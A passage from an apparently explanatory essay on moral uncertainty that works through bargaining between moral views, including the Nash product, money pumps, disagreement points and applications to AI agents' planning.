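Suppose the delegates settle the killing first and ignore the money. Killing is 1 point better than letting die on the utilitarian view and 19 points worse on the common-sense view. If Jenny kills with probability p, the utilitarian delegate gains p and the common-sense delegate gains 19(1 − p), each measured from its worse option. The product of the gains, 19p(1 − p), is largest when p is 1/2. The factor of 19 makes the product bigger but doesn't move its peak, so the common-sense delegate's larger stake doesn't affect the bargain.

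The delegates settle the money in the same way, with another coin toss. Each row of the table then has a probability of 1/4:

- Utilitarian view: (10 + 9 − 9 − 10) / 4 = 0
- Common-sense view: (−10 + 9 − 9 + 10) / 4 = 0

If the delegates settle both decisions together, they can do much better. Without a deal, they might toss one coin for control of both decisions, and each would again expect 0. But if Jenny lets two die and funds extinction-risk work, each view gets 9. Compared with separate coin tosses, each delegate gives up half a point on one decision and gains 9.5 on the other. The utilitarian delegate gains on the money, and the common-sense delegate gains on the killing.

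Removing the randomness, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do in one version of their market, makes the small bargains worse. If Jenny has 51% credence in utilitarianism and makes her two decisions separately, the utilitarian delegate decides both. She kills one person and funds extinction-risk work, which scores −10 on the common-sense view. If she makes the decisions together, both delegates still prefer the plan that scores 9 on each view.

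Grouping decisions into one bargain makes no difference when the decisions are all alike. An agent that faces the original shrimp case every month, with the same two charities and constant returns, splits its money 90/10 whether its delegates bargain monthly or once a year. The delegates gain from a larger bargain only when they disagree about which decisions matter most, or when one decision affects another.

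### Does adding avoid the problem?

If Jenny treats the table's values as a common scale and maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she compares 1 point with 19 in the killing decision and lets two die. She compares 19 points with 1 in the money decision and funds extinction-risk work. She would make the same choices if she compared all four rows at once, because each view's value for a row is the sum of its values for the two decisions. She would also make the same choices under a wide range of weights. She would kill only if a point on the utilitarian view counted more than 19 times as much as a point on the common-sense view, and she would help the homeless only if a common-sense point counted more than 19 times as much as a utilitarian one.

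Greaves and Cotton-Barratt claim this advantage only for cases where every moral view treats the issues as separable. If an agent decides separately whether to buy a stunning machine for a shrimp farm and whether to train the farm's workers to use one, it may reject both, since neither does any good without the other. A maximizer also has to consider such decisions together.

The advantage also depends on fixed scales. Suppose Jenny has equal credence in each view. If she rescales each view from 0 to 1 at each decision, both decisions are ties. If she rescales over all four rows instead, the row where she lets two die and funds extinction-risk work scores 0.95 on both views, and no other row averages more than 0.5. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite an unpublished paper by Lloyd for the point that this kind of rule has its own small-worlds problem. Rescaling at each choice also led to the dominated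 plan in Gustafsson's news example.

This weakens the case against bargaining, because Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mainly compare bargaining with a version of expected choiceworthiness that sets each view's scale by how widely its values spread across the options. If that version sets the scales separately for each decision, it loses the advantage they claim for it. In the published 2024 version of their paper, they call it an open question which of the two approaches is better.

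### Why not bargain over everything?

The largest possible bargain would cover the agent's whole life, or an AI's whole deployment, and would specify what to do in every possible situation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as the most fundamental way to describe a decision, but nobody could use it. Suppose an agent will face ten yes-or-no choices, with one of two possible events before each. A complete plan must cover 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 situations. There are 2²⁰⁴⁶ such plans, a number with 616 digits.

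The delegates therefore have to bargain over a smaller set of decisions, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any choice of set will look arbitrary, since there is no clear reason to group this week's decisions together but not this month's. The choice wouldn't matter much if most small worlds led to roughly the same answer, but Jenny's case shows that they don't.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives a more ordinary example. A student has 40% credence in a view that puts existential risk first and 60% in a view that puts poverty first. She has to choose a career and decide where to donate. On the first view, her time and money do five times as much good in AI safety as in fighting poverty. On the second, they do twice as much good in fighting poverty as in AI safety.

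Suppose her career and her donations are each worth 100 units, and a career split between two fields achieves half as much per hour. If she divides both by credence, poverty gets 30 units from her work and 60 from her donations, and AI safety gets 20 and 40. This is worth (5 × 60) + 90 = 390 on the existential-risk view and (2 × 90) + 60 = 240 on the poverty view. If the delegates negotiate over both decisions together, she can work full-time on poverty and donate everything to AI safety, which is worth 600 on the first view and 300 on the second.

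Plant doesn't think this counts against bargaining in principle. Planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts, and that is no reason to follow simplistic rules. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection is about more than complexity. A maximizer with fixed scales can ignore its other decisions when they are separable from the one it faces. A bargainer in Jenny's position can't, even though her two decisions don't affect each other.

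Lloyd chooses the large bargain, since the contracts in his market can cover any future choice. This avoids setting an arbitrary limit on which choices the bargain covers, but even in his simplest examples of contracts about the future, he has to assume that the agent will never face another decision.

As a shortcut, the delegates could agree once on an exchange rate for the agent to apply to each decision as it came up. In Jenny's case, any rate between 1/19 and 19 gives the plan worth 9 to both. But while the agreement lasts, the agent is a single maximizer.

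### Bargaining over what the agent can decide

Kaczmarek and colleagues instead argue that a theory of moral uncertainty is meant to help an agent decide what to do, so the agent's options should be the plans it can decide on now, a view they call decisionism. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so her delegates should bargain over all four, and she should let two die and fund extinction-risk work. Nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life, except perhaps someone about to die, so a human agent almost never has to consider the grandest world.

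This gives a reason to draw the line in one place rather than another, but it depends on human limits. An AI agent might be able to commit to far longer plans. A list of answers to 300 yes-or-no questions fits into 38 bytes of memory, and software can follow such a list exactly. Under decisionism, the agent's delegates should therefore bargain over all 2³⁰⁰ possible lists (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The agent could commit to any one of these lists but couldn't compare them all. If the decisions are separable, it can search for a good compromise by trying different exchange rates between the views. If they aren't, it may have no way to find the compromise that decisionism requires.

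Decisionism also makes the right choice depend on the agent's abilities. Imagine two AI agents with the same credences, both facing Jenny's decisions as separate tasks. One can't carry a plan from one task to the next, so it tosses two coins, for an expected value of 0 on each view. The other can plan across tasks and gets 9 on each view. This difference seems acceptable, since the second agent has options the first lacks. But a developer decides, perhaps to save money, how much an agent remembers and how long it runs, and so also decides what its delegates can bargain over.

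An AI agent's ability to commit also depends on the people who control it. If its owner can reassign it tomorrow, it can't be sure of carrying out a plan for next year, however good its memory is. The agent must also be unwilling to reopen the deal. For example, once Jenny has let two people die, her common-sense delegate would rather help the homeless, for a score of 10 instead of 9.

Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what it takes to be able to decide on a plan. For example, the rule "Always maximize this weighted sum" is short but covers every future choice. If adopting it counts as deciding on a complete plan, even a person can choose among plans for a whole life, as long as each plan follows from a simple rule. If it doesn't count, because the person can't foresee what the rule will require, an AI may not be able to decide on a complete plan either.

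### How many views are there?

The outcome can also depend on how the agent counts its moral views. Suppose it has 50% credence in a human view and 50% in an animal view, and splits 100 units of resources equally among the views on its list. It then notices that the animal view has four versions, which differ over how to weigh many mild pains against one severe pain.

| Views on the list | People get | Animals get |
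|---|---|---|
| One human view, one animal view | 50 | 50 |
| One human view, four versions of the animal view | 20 | 80 |
| Four versions of the human view, one animal view | 80 | 20 |

Dividing resources in proportion to the agent's credence in each view avoids this, as in the shrimp case. But the agent must not set its credences by spreading them evenly over the listed views, because then whoever writes the list also sets the shares.

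Duplicating a view doesn't change the Nash product, provided that each gain is raised to the power of the view's credence. For example, if one view with 90% credence becomes nine identical views with 10% each, the product of their nine factors equals the original factor. Kaczmarek and colleagues use an unweighted version, in which every delegate's gain counts equally. The difference matters when views are duplicated, though they say it is unimportant for their purposes.

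The shrimp-farm water project shows how much. It is worth 0.95 per unit of money on the humans-only view and 600 on the all-animals view. The credences are again 90% and 10%, and the disagreement point is the 90/10 split.

- With one delegate for each view, the unweighted product is largest when all 100 goes to the water project. This is worth 95 on the humans-only view and 60,000 on the all-animals view.
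- With nine identical delegates for the humans-only view, the unweighted product is largest when 35 goes to the water project and 65 to the human charity. This is worth about 98 and 21,000.
- The weighted product gives the second result however many delegates there are.

Lloyd's rule isn't affected by duplicates either, because it depends only on the delegate who ranks a deal lowest. But this means the rule divides the gains from a deal without regard to credence, so a delegate with 1% credence counts as much as one with 99%.

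In a market of delegates, two versions of a view that differ only in scale, such as Gustafsson's two versions of utilitarianism, are also duplicates. But a single maximizer that can compare them could change its whole budget when credence moves from one to the other. Lloyd responds that such comparisons between views are meaningless.

### Versions that are almost the same

Plant says that one advantage bargaining has over My Favourite Theory is that it is robust to how one divides up moral views. This is true when a view is split into exact duplicates and the bargaining rule takes account of credence. But real versions of a view usually differ in some way, and then the result depends on the details.

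Small differences between versions of a view can have small effects on the allocation. If the humans-only view values a unit spent on the water project at 0.9, the weighted product puts 25 into the project. If that view splits into two equally credible versions, which value the unit at 0.95 and 0.85, the project gets about 24.

But a version with very little credence can block a deal if every delegate has to consent. Suppose the value is 0.95 again, and 1 of the humans-only view's 90 percentage points belongs to a version that sees no value in the water project. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider only deals that leave every view at least as well off as it would be without one, so this version's delegate would insist that the human charity keep its 90. The all-animals delegate would then do best to spend the remaining 10 on the shrimp charity, as it would have done anyway, so there is no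 deal to make. A market can avoid this by letting the other two delegates contract with their own 99 units without the third's consent.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem when the agent can't divide its money and takes the option most likely to win the draw. Suppose it has one grant to give, with 60% credence in the human view and 40% in the animal view, so a human charity gets the grant. The human view then splits into two versions with 30% each. One ranks malaria nets first and the other deworming, and on each version the other's top choice is 90% as good as its own. The animal charity is now the most likely winner, at 40%.

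The human delegates could prevent this by backing the same charity, but they negotiate as if the draw will decide. Without an agreement, the delegate who favours nets expects (0.3 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.57. If both back deworming, it expects 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it refuses, and the other delegate refuses to back nets for the same reason. Tossing a coin to decide which charity to back would also give each of them 0.57, so they have no reason to agree to that either. Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same weakness, because its delegates also expect a lottery that never takes place. The agent could treat nets and deworming as one option when it counts votes, but then it would need a rule for how similar two charities have to be.

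## Can multiplying the views' gains replace adding them?

Whether delegates bargain over one decision or a whole year of them, they can often find several plans that all of them prefer to having no deal. The Nash product picks one. For each view, the agent takes the plan's expected value u and subtracts the value d at the disagreement point. It then raises each gain to the power of the agent's credence p in that view, and multiplies the results:

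(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

The plan with the largest product also has the largest value of p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + …, because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The rule therefore still adds, but it adds logarithms of expected gains, so an extra unit counts for less the more a view has already gained.

The logarithmic agent that turned down a gamble both delegates wanted took the logarithm of each possible outcome and then averaged. Maximizing the Nash product is similar, but it means averaging within each view first and taking the logarithm afterwards. An agent that does this can't turn down a gamble that raises every view's expected gain, because the gamble also raises the product. But it violates independence, which the logarithmic agent satisfied.

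### Nash's four axioms

John Nash derived the product in 1950, for two bargainers and without the credences. He showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Pareto optimality: no available plan is a Pareto improvement on the chosen one.
- Symmetry: if the bargainers' situations are mirror images, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of one bargainer's values doesn't change the chosen plan.
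- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing plans that weren't chosen changes nothing, as long as the disagreement point stays put.

The proof starts by rescaling both bargainers' values so that disagreement is worth (0, 0) and the plan with the largest product of gains is worth (1, 1). No available plan can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such a plan into (1, 1) would raise the product. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the problem would be symmetrical, and the first two axioms would select (1, 1). By the fourth axiom, removing the pairs that aren't actually available doesn't change which plan is selected, and by the third, neither does undoing the rescaling.

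Dropping symmetry allows unequal exponents, and for moral uncertainty the natural exponents are the credences.

People dispute the fourth axiom most often, arguing that a bargainer's aspirations may depend on the best result it could have had. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a weaker version compelling, one that covers only Pareto-dominated options. Suppose Abdullah, the grant-maker choosing between cash transfers and vegan leaflets, gets two more applications. One would eradicate a local disease that affects humans and some animals, and scores 15 on the all-species view and 9 on the humans-only view. The other would inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines, and scores −50 and 0 on the same two views.

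Nobody would fund the rat study, but including it on the list can change which project wins. With equal credences and each view rescaled from 0 to 1, the disease project beats cash transfers by 0.70 to 0.50 when the rat study isn't listed. When it is, the all-species scale extends down to −50, and cash transfers win by 0.93 to 0.91. The Nash product also switches to cash transfers if the disagreement point is each view's worst option on the whole list, but still favors the disease project if that point leaves out dominated options.

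### Why the number of shrimp drops out

The shrimp case gives 90% credence to the humans-only view and 10% to the all-animals view. If the shrimp charity turns out to help 1,000 times as many shrimp per unit of money, every plan's product is multiplied by 1,000^0.1, or almost exactly 2. To keep the numbers simple, the table measures gains relative to spending nothing and leaves out the small value that the all-animals view puts on the human charity.

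| People / shrimp | Product if a unit of money does 1,000 units of good for shrimp | Product if it does 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 / 1 | 125 | 249 |
| 90 / 10 | 144 | 288 |
| 50 / 50 | 100 | 199 |

The 90/10 split scores highest in both columns, and it would do so with any other multiplier. So the number of animals can't dominate how the budget is split just by being large.

This protection covers only changes that multiply all of a view's gains by the same factor. If the shrimp charity became twice as effective and the shrimp-farm water project didn't, the weighted product would put 50 into the water project instead of 35, because the animal delegate could do better without a deal and would demand more from one. The split also depends on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the rule can give all the resources to a view with 1% credence if failing to agree would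 be disastrous on the other view and nearly harmless on that one.

Scale invariance also makes the split unresponsive to good evidence. Suppose the animal delegate was sure that shrimp are sentient and now thinks there is only a 0.2% chance. The shrimp charity's expected value falls from 1,000 to 2 per unit of money, against 1 for the human charity. If gains are measured from each view's worst outcome, maximizing the Nash product still gives the shrimp charity 10. If the chance fell below 0.1%, the animal delegate would prefer the human charity, and the shrimp charity would get nothing. Between certainty and that threshold, nothing the agent learns about shrimp sentience changes the split, unless it also changes the agent's credence in the moral views.

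### A geometric average across views

In the forum series *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups the Nash product with other techniques that maximize a geometric expectation. An ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results, while a geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For an even chance of 50 or 200, the ordinary expectation is 125 and the geometric one is √(50 × 200) = 100. Another technique in this family is Kelly betting, which sizes each bet to maximize the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth.

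Under the proposal, an agent with several moral views first calculates each view's value as an ordinary expectation over what might happen. It then takes the geometric expectation of these values across views, using its credences in the views as the probabilities.

Garrabrant accepts that this breaks independence and argues that independence is the thing to give up. His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who make decisions as one agent. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which would be far better for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. With invented values:

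| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| California | 10 | 2 | 20 |

If the choice is between Atlanta and Boston, they pick Boston. But say there is an 80% chance that Bob gets the job, in which case they will move to California. The plan "California if possible, otherwise Boston" is worth 8.8 to Bob and 2 to Alice, for a product of 17.6. "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" is worth 8.2 and 2.2, for a product of 18.04. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses their order, which violates independence.

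Garrabrant thinks the couple are being reasonable, because Bob does so well in most of the possible futures that Alice should have her way in the rest. If the job falls through and somebody offers to switch them to Boston for a penny, they refuse, because they are still following the plan they made together.

This describes reasonably well how decent people treat each other, but it assumes that Bob can't compensate Alice in some other way. Delegates who share a budget usually can compensate each other, so an agent dividing money needs this kind of fairness less than a couple choosing a city does.

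### Splitting the pot

The violation is starkest in the case that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call Splitting the Pot. James, their undecided donor, can give to poverty relief or to animal welfare, and returns are linear. Suppose he has equal credence in two views, and each counts the whole budget as worth 1 if it goes to its own cause and 0 if it goes to the other. With a disagreement point of 0 on both views:

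| | Poverty view expects | Animal view expects | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to poverty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything to animals | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

James is indifferent between the two all-or-nothing gifts. If each is mixed with an even chance of the poverty gift, the first mixture is still the poverty gift and the second is the coin toss. Under independence, he would also be indifferent between these mixtures, but the product is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

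James's preference can reverse even without the zeros. He prefers a 95/5 split in favour of poverty, with a product of 0.22, to a 4/96 split, with a product of 0.20. Mixing each with an even chance of the 95/5 split leaves the first at 0.22 but raises the second to 0.50, so his preference reverses.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that this kind of caution guards against large gaps between the views' expected values but ignores risk that every view recognizes. A gamble that turns out either splendid or terrible on every view scores the same as a safe option with the same expected values. The rule therefore probably doesn't provide the kind of safety that someone cautious about moral uncertainty would want.

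*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) keeps the requirement that society respect unanimous preferences, but replaces independence with two other conditions. Under the first, which is weaker than independence, a society that is indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent between mixing them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 and mixing them with those probabilities swapped. Under the second, which contradicts independence, if people disagree about two options that society ranks equally, society must strictly prefer a fair coin toss between them. Together with continuity, these conditions hold exactly when the social ranking comes from a quadratic function of individual utilities that rises with each of them and favours even mixtures.

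With two equally credible views, the product of the gains is such a function, as long as both gains are positive. This no longer holds when the credences differ. If James has 90% credence in the poverty view, both all-or-nothing gifts still score 0, but a coin that picks poverty 90% of the time scores 0.72, while one that picks animals 90% of the time scores 0.12. Epstein and Segal's first condition requires the two coins to score the same, so an agent with unequal credences can't use their justification.

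### Paying for another toss

Suppose the gift is indivisible, so James goes for the coin toss.

1. Before the toss, each view expects 0.5, and the product is 0.5.
2. The coin picks poverty. The views now expect 1 and 0, so the product is 0.
3. A trader offers to toss again for 1% of the budget. Each view would expect 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, for a product of 0.495. That beats 0, so James pays.
4. The coin picks a cause, the product is 0 again, and the trader repeats his offer.

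After 100 rounds, James has about 37% of his budget left. The trader could also charge much more. Any positive product beats 0, so James would pay 99% of the budget for a single new toss. Even if the coin chose between a 95/5 split and a 5/95 split, he would pay up to 56%.

Looking ahead doesn't protect him if refusing ends the offers, since he can see that he will pay each time and still prefers that to stopping. If the money can be divided, he can easily avoid the pump by choosing the even split. It ties with the coin toss from the start, and once he has chosen it, no new toss can improve on 0.5. So this money pump mostly threatens agents that face indivisible choices.

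Such an agent also has a reason to avoid information. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that someone who uses a coin to be fair must not learn how it landed before deciding which side stands for which person. If James found out too early, he could no longer offer a fair lottery, so he would pay to stay ignorant.

An agent that maximizes the product of the views' gains afresh at each choice can make every view worse off, even if no trader exploits it. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows this for ex-ante prioritarianism, a theory about people's welfare. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. The ex-ante version applies a function with diminishing returns to each person's expected welfare and adds up the results. If the function is a logarithm and equally credible moral views take the place of people,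 this is the Nash rule.

To put numbers on his case, suppose a coin is flipped and the agent then chooses between two projects. The even project is worth 1 on each view. After heads, the lopsided project is worth 1.8 on the human view and 0.5 on the animal view, and after tails those values swap. Either way, the even project has a product of 1 and the lopsided one 0.95, so the agent always chooses the even project, for a value of 1 on each view. Always choosing the lopsided project would have had an expected value of 1.15 on each view. The agent's credences never change, so its response to moral evidence can't explain the loss.

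### Judging from the start

Both losses disappear if the agent applies the product once, to whole policies, and then sticks to the winner (resolute choice). These are James's policies as he sees them before the first toss:

| Policy | Poverty view | Animal view | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pay for one more toss, whatever the result | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
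| Pay for one more toss only if poverty wins | 0.2475 | 0.7475 | 0.43 |

He accepts the first result. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out for Diamond's coin, even a free second toss, offered only to the loser, would turn equal chances into one-quarter and three-quarters. In the two-project case, the agent that compares policies chooses the lopsided project both times.

Keeping a record of past spending can have the same effect. Suppose James will get a second, equal grant next year. If he lets poverty have this one and gives next year's to animals, each view ends up with 1. If he pays for a new toss and gives next year's grant to the loser, each view's expected total is 0.995, so he turns the trader away. When no further grant is coming, the record helps only if it is long. Once each cause has had 25 equal grants, one more to either barely changes the balance, and a new toss isn't worth 1%.

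Either way, the agent needs a date to count from, and Gustafsson again objects that any date is arbitrary. He considers counting from each agent's first choice. Suppose one agent starts work if the coin lands heads and a different one if it lands tails. Each begins after the toss, so each chooses the even project, and together their choices make up the plan that is worse on both views. Two copies of an AI system launched at different times could do this. Counting from the beginning of time would give all agents a common date, but an AI agent would then need credences from before it existed.

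His other objection is that the resolute agent gives up the protection that made the rule attractive. After heads, it knowingly takes 1.8 for one view and 0.5 for the other when it could have had 1 for each. A defender can reply that the views' delegates agreed to share expected gains, and the coin could have landed the other way. That reply seems good enough if the delegates actually made a deal before the toss. It is weaker if the agent only imagines, after the coin lands, what they would have agreed to.

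Violating independence doesn't necessarily make an agent collapse. The forum post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, whose title refers to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, gives an economy only as a "maybe-example" of this. People who care a lot about some event spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence if it doesn't happen. What the economy then does depends on how likely the event once seemed, which violates independence, but economies still last and grow more capable. Delegates who trade insurance with each other would behave in the same way.

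### The weighted sum inside the bargain

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a cleverer formula couldn't both split the budget and give the same answer before and after news, at least for rules that apply to every set of options. Suppose chance will decide which of two sets of options the agent faces. A rule is linear if planning for both sets in advance gives the same expected result as waiting and then choosing. Myerson showed that a linear rule that always picks Pareto-optimal plans must maximize a weighted sum. So the result of every other Pareto-optimal rule sometimes depends on when the agent applies it.

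The agent can, however, derive a set of weights from the bargain. Near the chosen plan, one more unit of value on a view raises the sum of logarithms by the view's credence divided by its gain. If the agent fixes these ratios as weights, the chosen plan also maximizes the weighted sum. The line in Nash's proof illustrates the same idea.

In a two-month version of the shrimp case, the budget is 100 each month, and the shrimp charity does 1,100 units of good per unit of money in the first month and 900 in the second. Bargaining separately each month gives the charity 10 each time, for a total of 180 units of good for people and 20,000 for shrimp. Bargaining over both months together gives the charity all 20 in the first month, which raises the total for shrimp to 22,000 and leaves the total for people at 180.

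The weights are then 0.9/180 = 0.005 for the human view and 0.1/22,000 ≈ 0.0000045 for the animal view. In the second month, a unit of money scores 0.005 if spent on people and 0.0041 if spent on shrimp, so people get everything, as planned. In the first month, both uses score exactly 0.005, so every split gives the same sum, and the agent has to remember that it planned 20. For two people, *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) found that the rules that satisfy Myerson's conditions and a weak form of Pareto optimality are exactly the weighted sums that break ties in an egalitarian way.

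A single maximizer could have taken every action the agent takes in carrying out its plan. In that sense the repaired Nash rule is coherent, since from its starting date it never picks a plan that another available plan beats on every view. But different options at the start would have produced different weights, so the agent has no exchange rate between the views that is independent of those options. Sticking to its first plan is enough to defeat the trader, but it doesn't settle how two copies with different starting dates should act together.

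Keeping the weights permanently fixed solves that problem but brings back the old one. If the shrimp charity unexpectedly does 1,200 units of good in the first month instead of 1,100, an agent maximizing the weighted sum gives it that month's entire budget. People end up with 100 over the two months instead of 180, because of a 9% improvement in a charity that the agent is 90% sure does no good.

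## What happens when the views renegotiate?

Delegates who can renegotiate would avoid the sudden swings that come with permanently fixed weights. But each renegotiation starts from a disagreement point, and where that point lies can affect the outcome more than the credence in each view does.

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what happens if talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral views have no obvious equivalent, because their bargaining is only a metaphor, and suggest choosing whichever point gives the most satisfactory theory. An AI agent could have a real disagreement point, because a developer could program what the agent does when its delegates deadlock.

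### Four possible fallbacks

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider each view's worst outcome, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each delegate's chance of controlling everything equals the agent's credence in its view. In a market of delegates, each one spends its own share. If the only options are the human charity and the shrimp charity, all four lead to a split of about 90/10. Adding the shrimp-farm water project separates them:

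| Disagreement point | Value on the humans-only view | Value on the all-animals view | Plan with the largest Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each view's worst charity gets everything | 0 | 100 | 100 to the water project |
| The agent spends nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 to the water project |
| Lottery by credence | 90 | 10,090 | 35 to the water project, 65 to the human charity |
| Each delegate spends its share | 90 | 10,090 | 35 to the water project, 65 to the human charity |

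The human delegate accepts a plan worth 95 when deadlock is worth 0 to it, but holds out for about 98 when deadlock is worth 90.

The lottery and the shares match here only because returns are linear. If value is the square root of spending, a sure 90 is worth 9.5 to the human delegate and a 90% chance of 100 is worth 9. A sure 10 is worth 3.2 to the animal delegate and a 10% chance of 100 is worth 1. Both delegates would therefore rather fall back on shares. In the flooded mine, dividing the bricks kills every animal, so both would rather fall back on a coin toss.

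A lottery is also dangerous if the agent actually runs it. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagine an agent with 0.1% credence in a view that favours shutting down the internet forever. If the agent draws a view at every step, it will almost certainly shut down the internet eventually, and the chance reaches 63% after 1,000 draws. Drawing once before deployment would help, but many teams may deploy agents, each with its own draw, and each change in credences would seem to call for a new one.

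### How a 1% view can take everything

Suppose the agent can fund people (a₁), fund shrimp (a₂), or divide its money between them. The human view has credence p₁ and values u₁, the animal view has p₂ and u₂, and d is the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the agent gives everything to shrimp if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

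When all the money goes to shrimp, moving a little of it to people raises the logarithm of the human view's gain and lowers the logarithm of the animal view's gain. The condition holds when the decrease is larger than the increase, after each is weighted by the credence in its view.

Now give the human view 99% credence and the animal view 1%, so that p₂/p₁ is 1/99. Suppose deadlock is exactly as good for the animal view as funding people. The second bracket is then 1, and the condition becomes

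u₁(a₂) − u₁(d) > 99 × (u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂))

So the animal view gets the whole budget if the human view's loss from deadlock would be more than 99 times the difference in value between the two options. This loss is measured from the shrimp option, which the human delegate already dislikes.

For example, suppose funding people is worth 1 and funding shrimp 0 on the human view, and the reverse on the animal view. If deadlock is worth 0 on both views, people get 99% of the money. Each point by which deadlock is worse on the human view lowers their share by one percentage point, so they get nothing if deadlock is worth −99 on that view.

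If deadlock is terrible for both views, the result reverses. For example, if deadlock has a value of −100 on each view, people get everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether real cases meet their condition, since that depends on the choice of disagreement point.

### Threats between delegates

If the disagreement point is what the delegates would do with their own shares, a delegate could try to make it worse for the others. Suppose the human delegate owns 99 units of money, the animal delegate owns 1, and each unit does 1 unit of good for the cause it goes to. The animal delegate announces that, without a deal, it will spend its unit on something that does c units of harm on the human view and nothing for shrimp.

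Deadlock is now worth 99 − c to the human delegate and 0 to the animal delegate. The Nash product is largest when people get 99.99 − c/100. The animal delegate therefore gains from the threat only if c is above 99, and it gets the whole budget if c is 9,999. For a threat like this to work, a delegate with a small share must be able to do harm with far less money than it takes to do the same amount of good.

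The human delegate can make threats too, and it has 99 times as much money to back them. If each unit of money can do 1 unit of harm to either side, and both delegates threaten to spend everything on harm, people get all 100 units of money. The animal delegate loses the 1 unit it would have kept if neither had made threats.

Plant discusses a cruder use of power, in which the delegate with more credence imposes its choice. His agent has 60% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible and 40% that it is seriously wrong, and would prefer the meat to a salad. The first delegate could insist on meat, but the second also owns a share of the agent's future money and time, and could later refuse to cooperate on something the first cares about more. Plant therefore expects the agent to eat the salad, perhaps in return for more charity work. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma,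 a game in which players who will meet again have reason to cooperate. The second delegate has less leverage if the agent will soon shut down.

An agent can rule out threats by assuming that, without a deal, each delegate spends its share as its own view recommends. This doesn't remove bad fallbacks that nobody has threatened. If the agent does nothing during a deadlock, and doing nothing is disastrous on one view, the other view's delegate gets the same advantage a successful threat would give it.

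### What moves the disagreement point?

The shares change when the agent's credences change. If its credence in the all-animals view rises from 10% to 20%, the value of deadlock falls from 90 to 80 on the humans-only view and rises from 10,090 to 20,080 on the all-animals view. The water project then gets all 100 instead of 35.

Earlier spending also affects which bargains the delegates can reach. Suppose the water project appears in the middle of the year, when the animal delegate has spent all 10 of its units and the human delegate has 45 left. The human delegate won't fund the project alone, because the human charity is slightly better on its view, and the animal delegate has nothing left to offer. If the animal delegate had saved 5 units, the two would have put 17.5 into the project. So delegates have a reason to hold money back for future bargains, even when spending it now would do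 more good.

The effect of a new option depends on the fallback if the delegates fail to agree. If each delegate would then spend its own share, a new option that one view prefers to its old favourite strengthens that view's delegate. If the fallback is each view's worst outcome, a new option that is terrible on one view can weaken that view's delegate.

### Would a delegate block moral inquiry?

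Since more credence brings more resources, a delegate that expects to lose credence has a reason to stop the agent from thinking about ethics. Plant gives the example of a philanthropist with 40% credence in a view that prioritizes AI safety and 60% in one that prioritizes poverty. She suspects that studying moral philosophy would leave her with 50% in each, so the AI-safety delegate would gain and the poverty delegate would lose. (Plant's text swaps the two.) Plant is unsure whether the poverty delegate would stop her from studying, or whether the AI-safety delegate would use its share of her time to study anyway.

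The example is flawed because a consistent agent can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average. If she expects to be at 50% after studying, she should be at 50% now. Studying may raise or lower her credence from 40%, but the average of the possible results, weighted by their probability, has to be 40%.

The delegates' expectations may differ from the agent's, because each delegate is certain that its own view is right. In Gustafsson's example, a paper favours the correct view with probability 0.6 and raises the agent's credence in the favoured view from 50% to 60%. View 1's delegate expects the agent's credence in View 1 to be (0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 40%) = 52%, and View 2's delegate expects the same for View 2. If shares follow credence, both would want the agent to read the paper. Each would accept spending up to 3.8 of a budget of 100 on it, since 52% of the remaining 96.2 is about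 50, the share it would get without the paper.

A delegate would still oppose inquiry it thought was biased, for example if it believed that philosophy courses made people utilitarians whether or not utilitarianism was true. It would also oppose inquiry if it already controlled everything. When an agent can't divide a decision and always follows the option most likely to win the draw, a delegate with 60% credence wins every disagreement with a single rival, so moral evidence can't improve its position and might make it lose control.

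Plant also asks how the agent can learn anything if all its delegates are certain. He suggests adding undecided delegates who could form a view. A simpler answer is that the agent learns and reassigns the shares, while the delegates stay as they are.

### Shifting weight to the better forecaster

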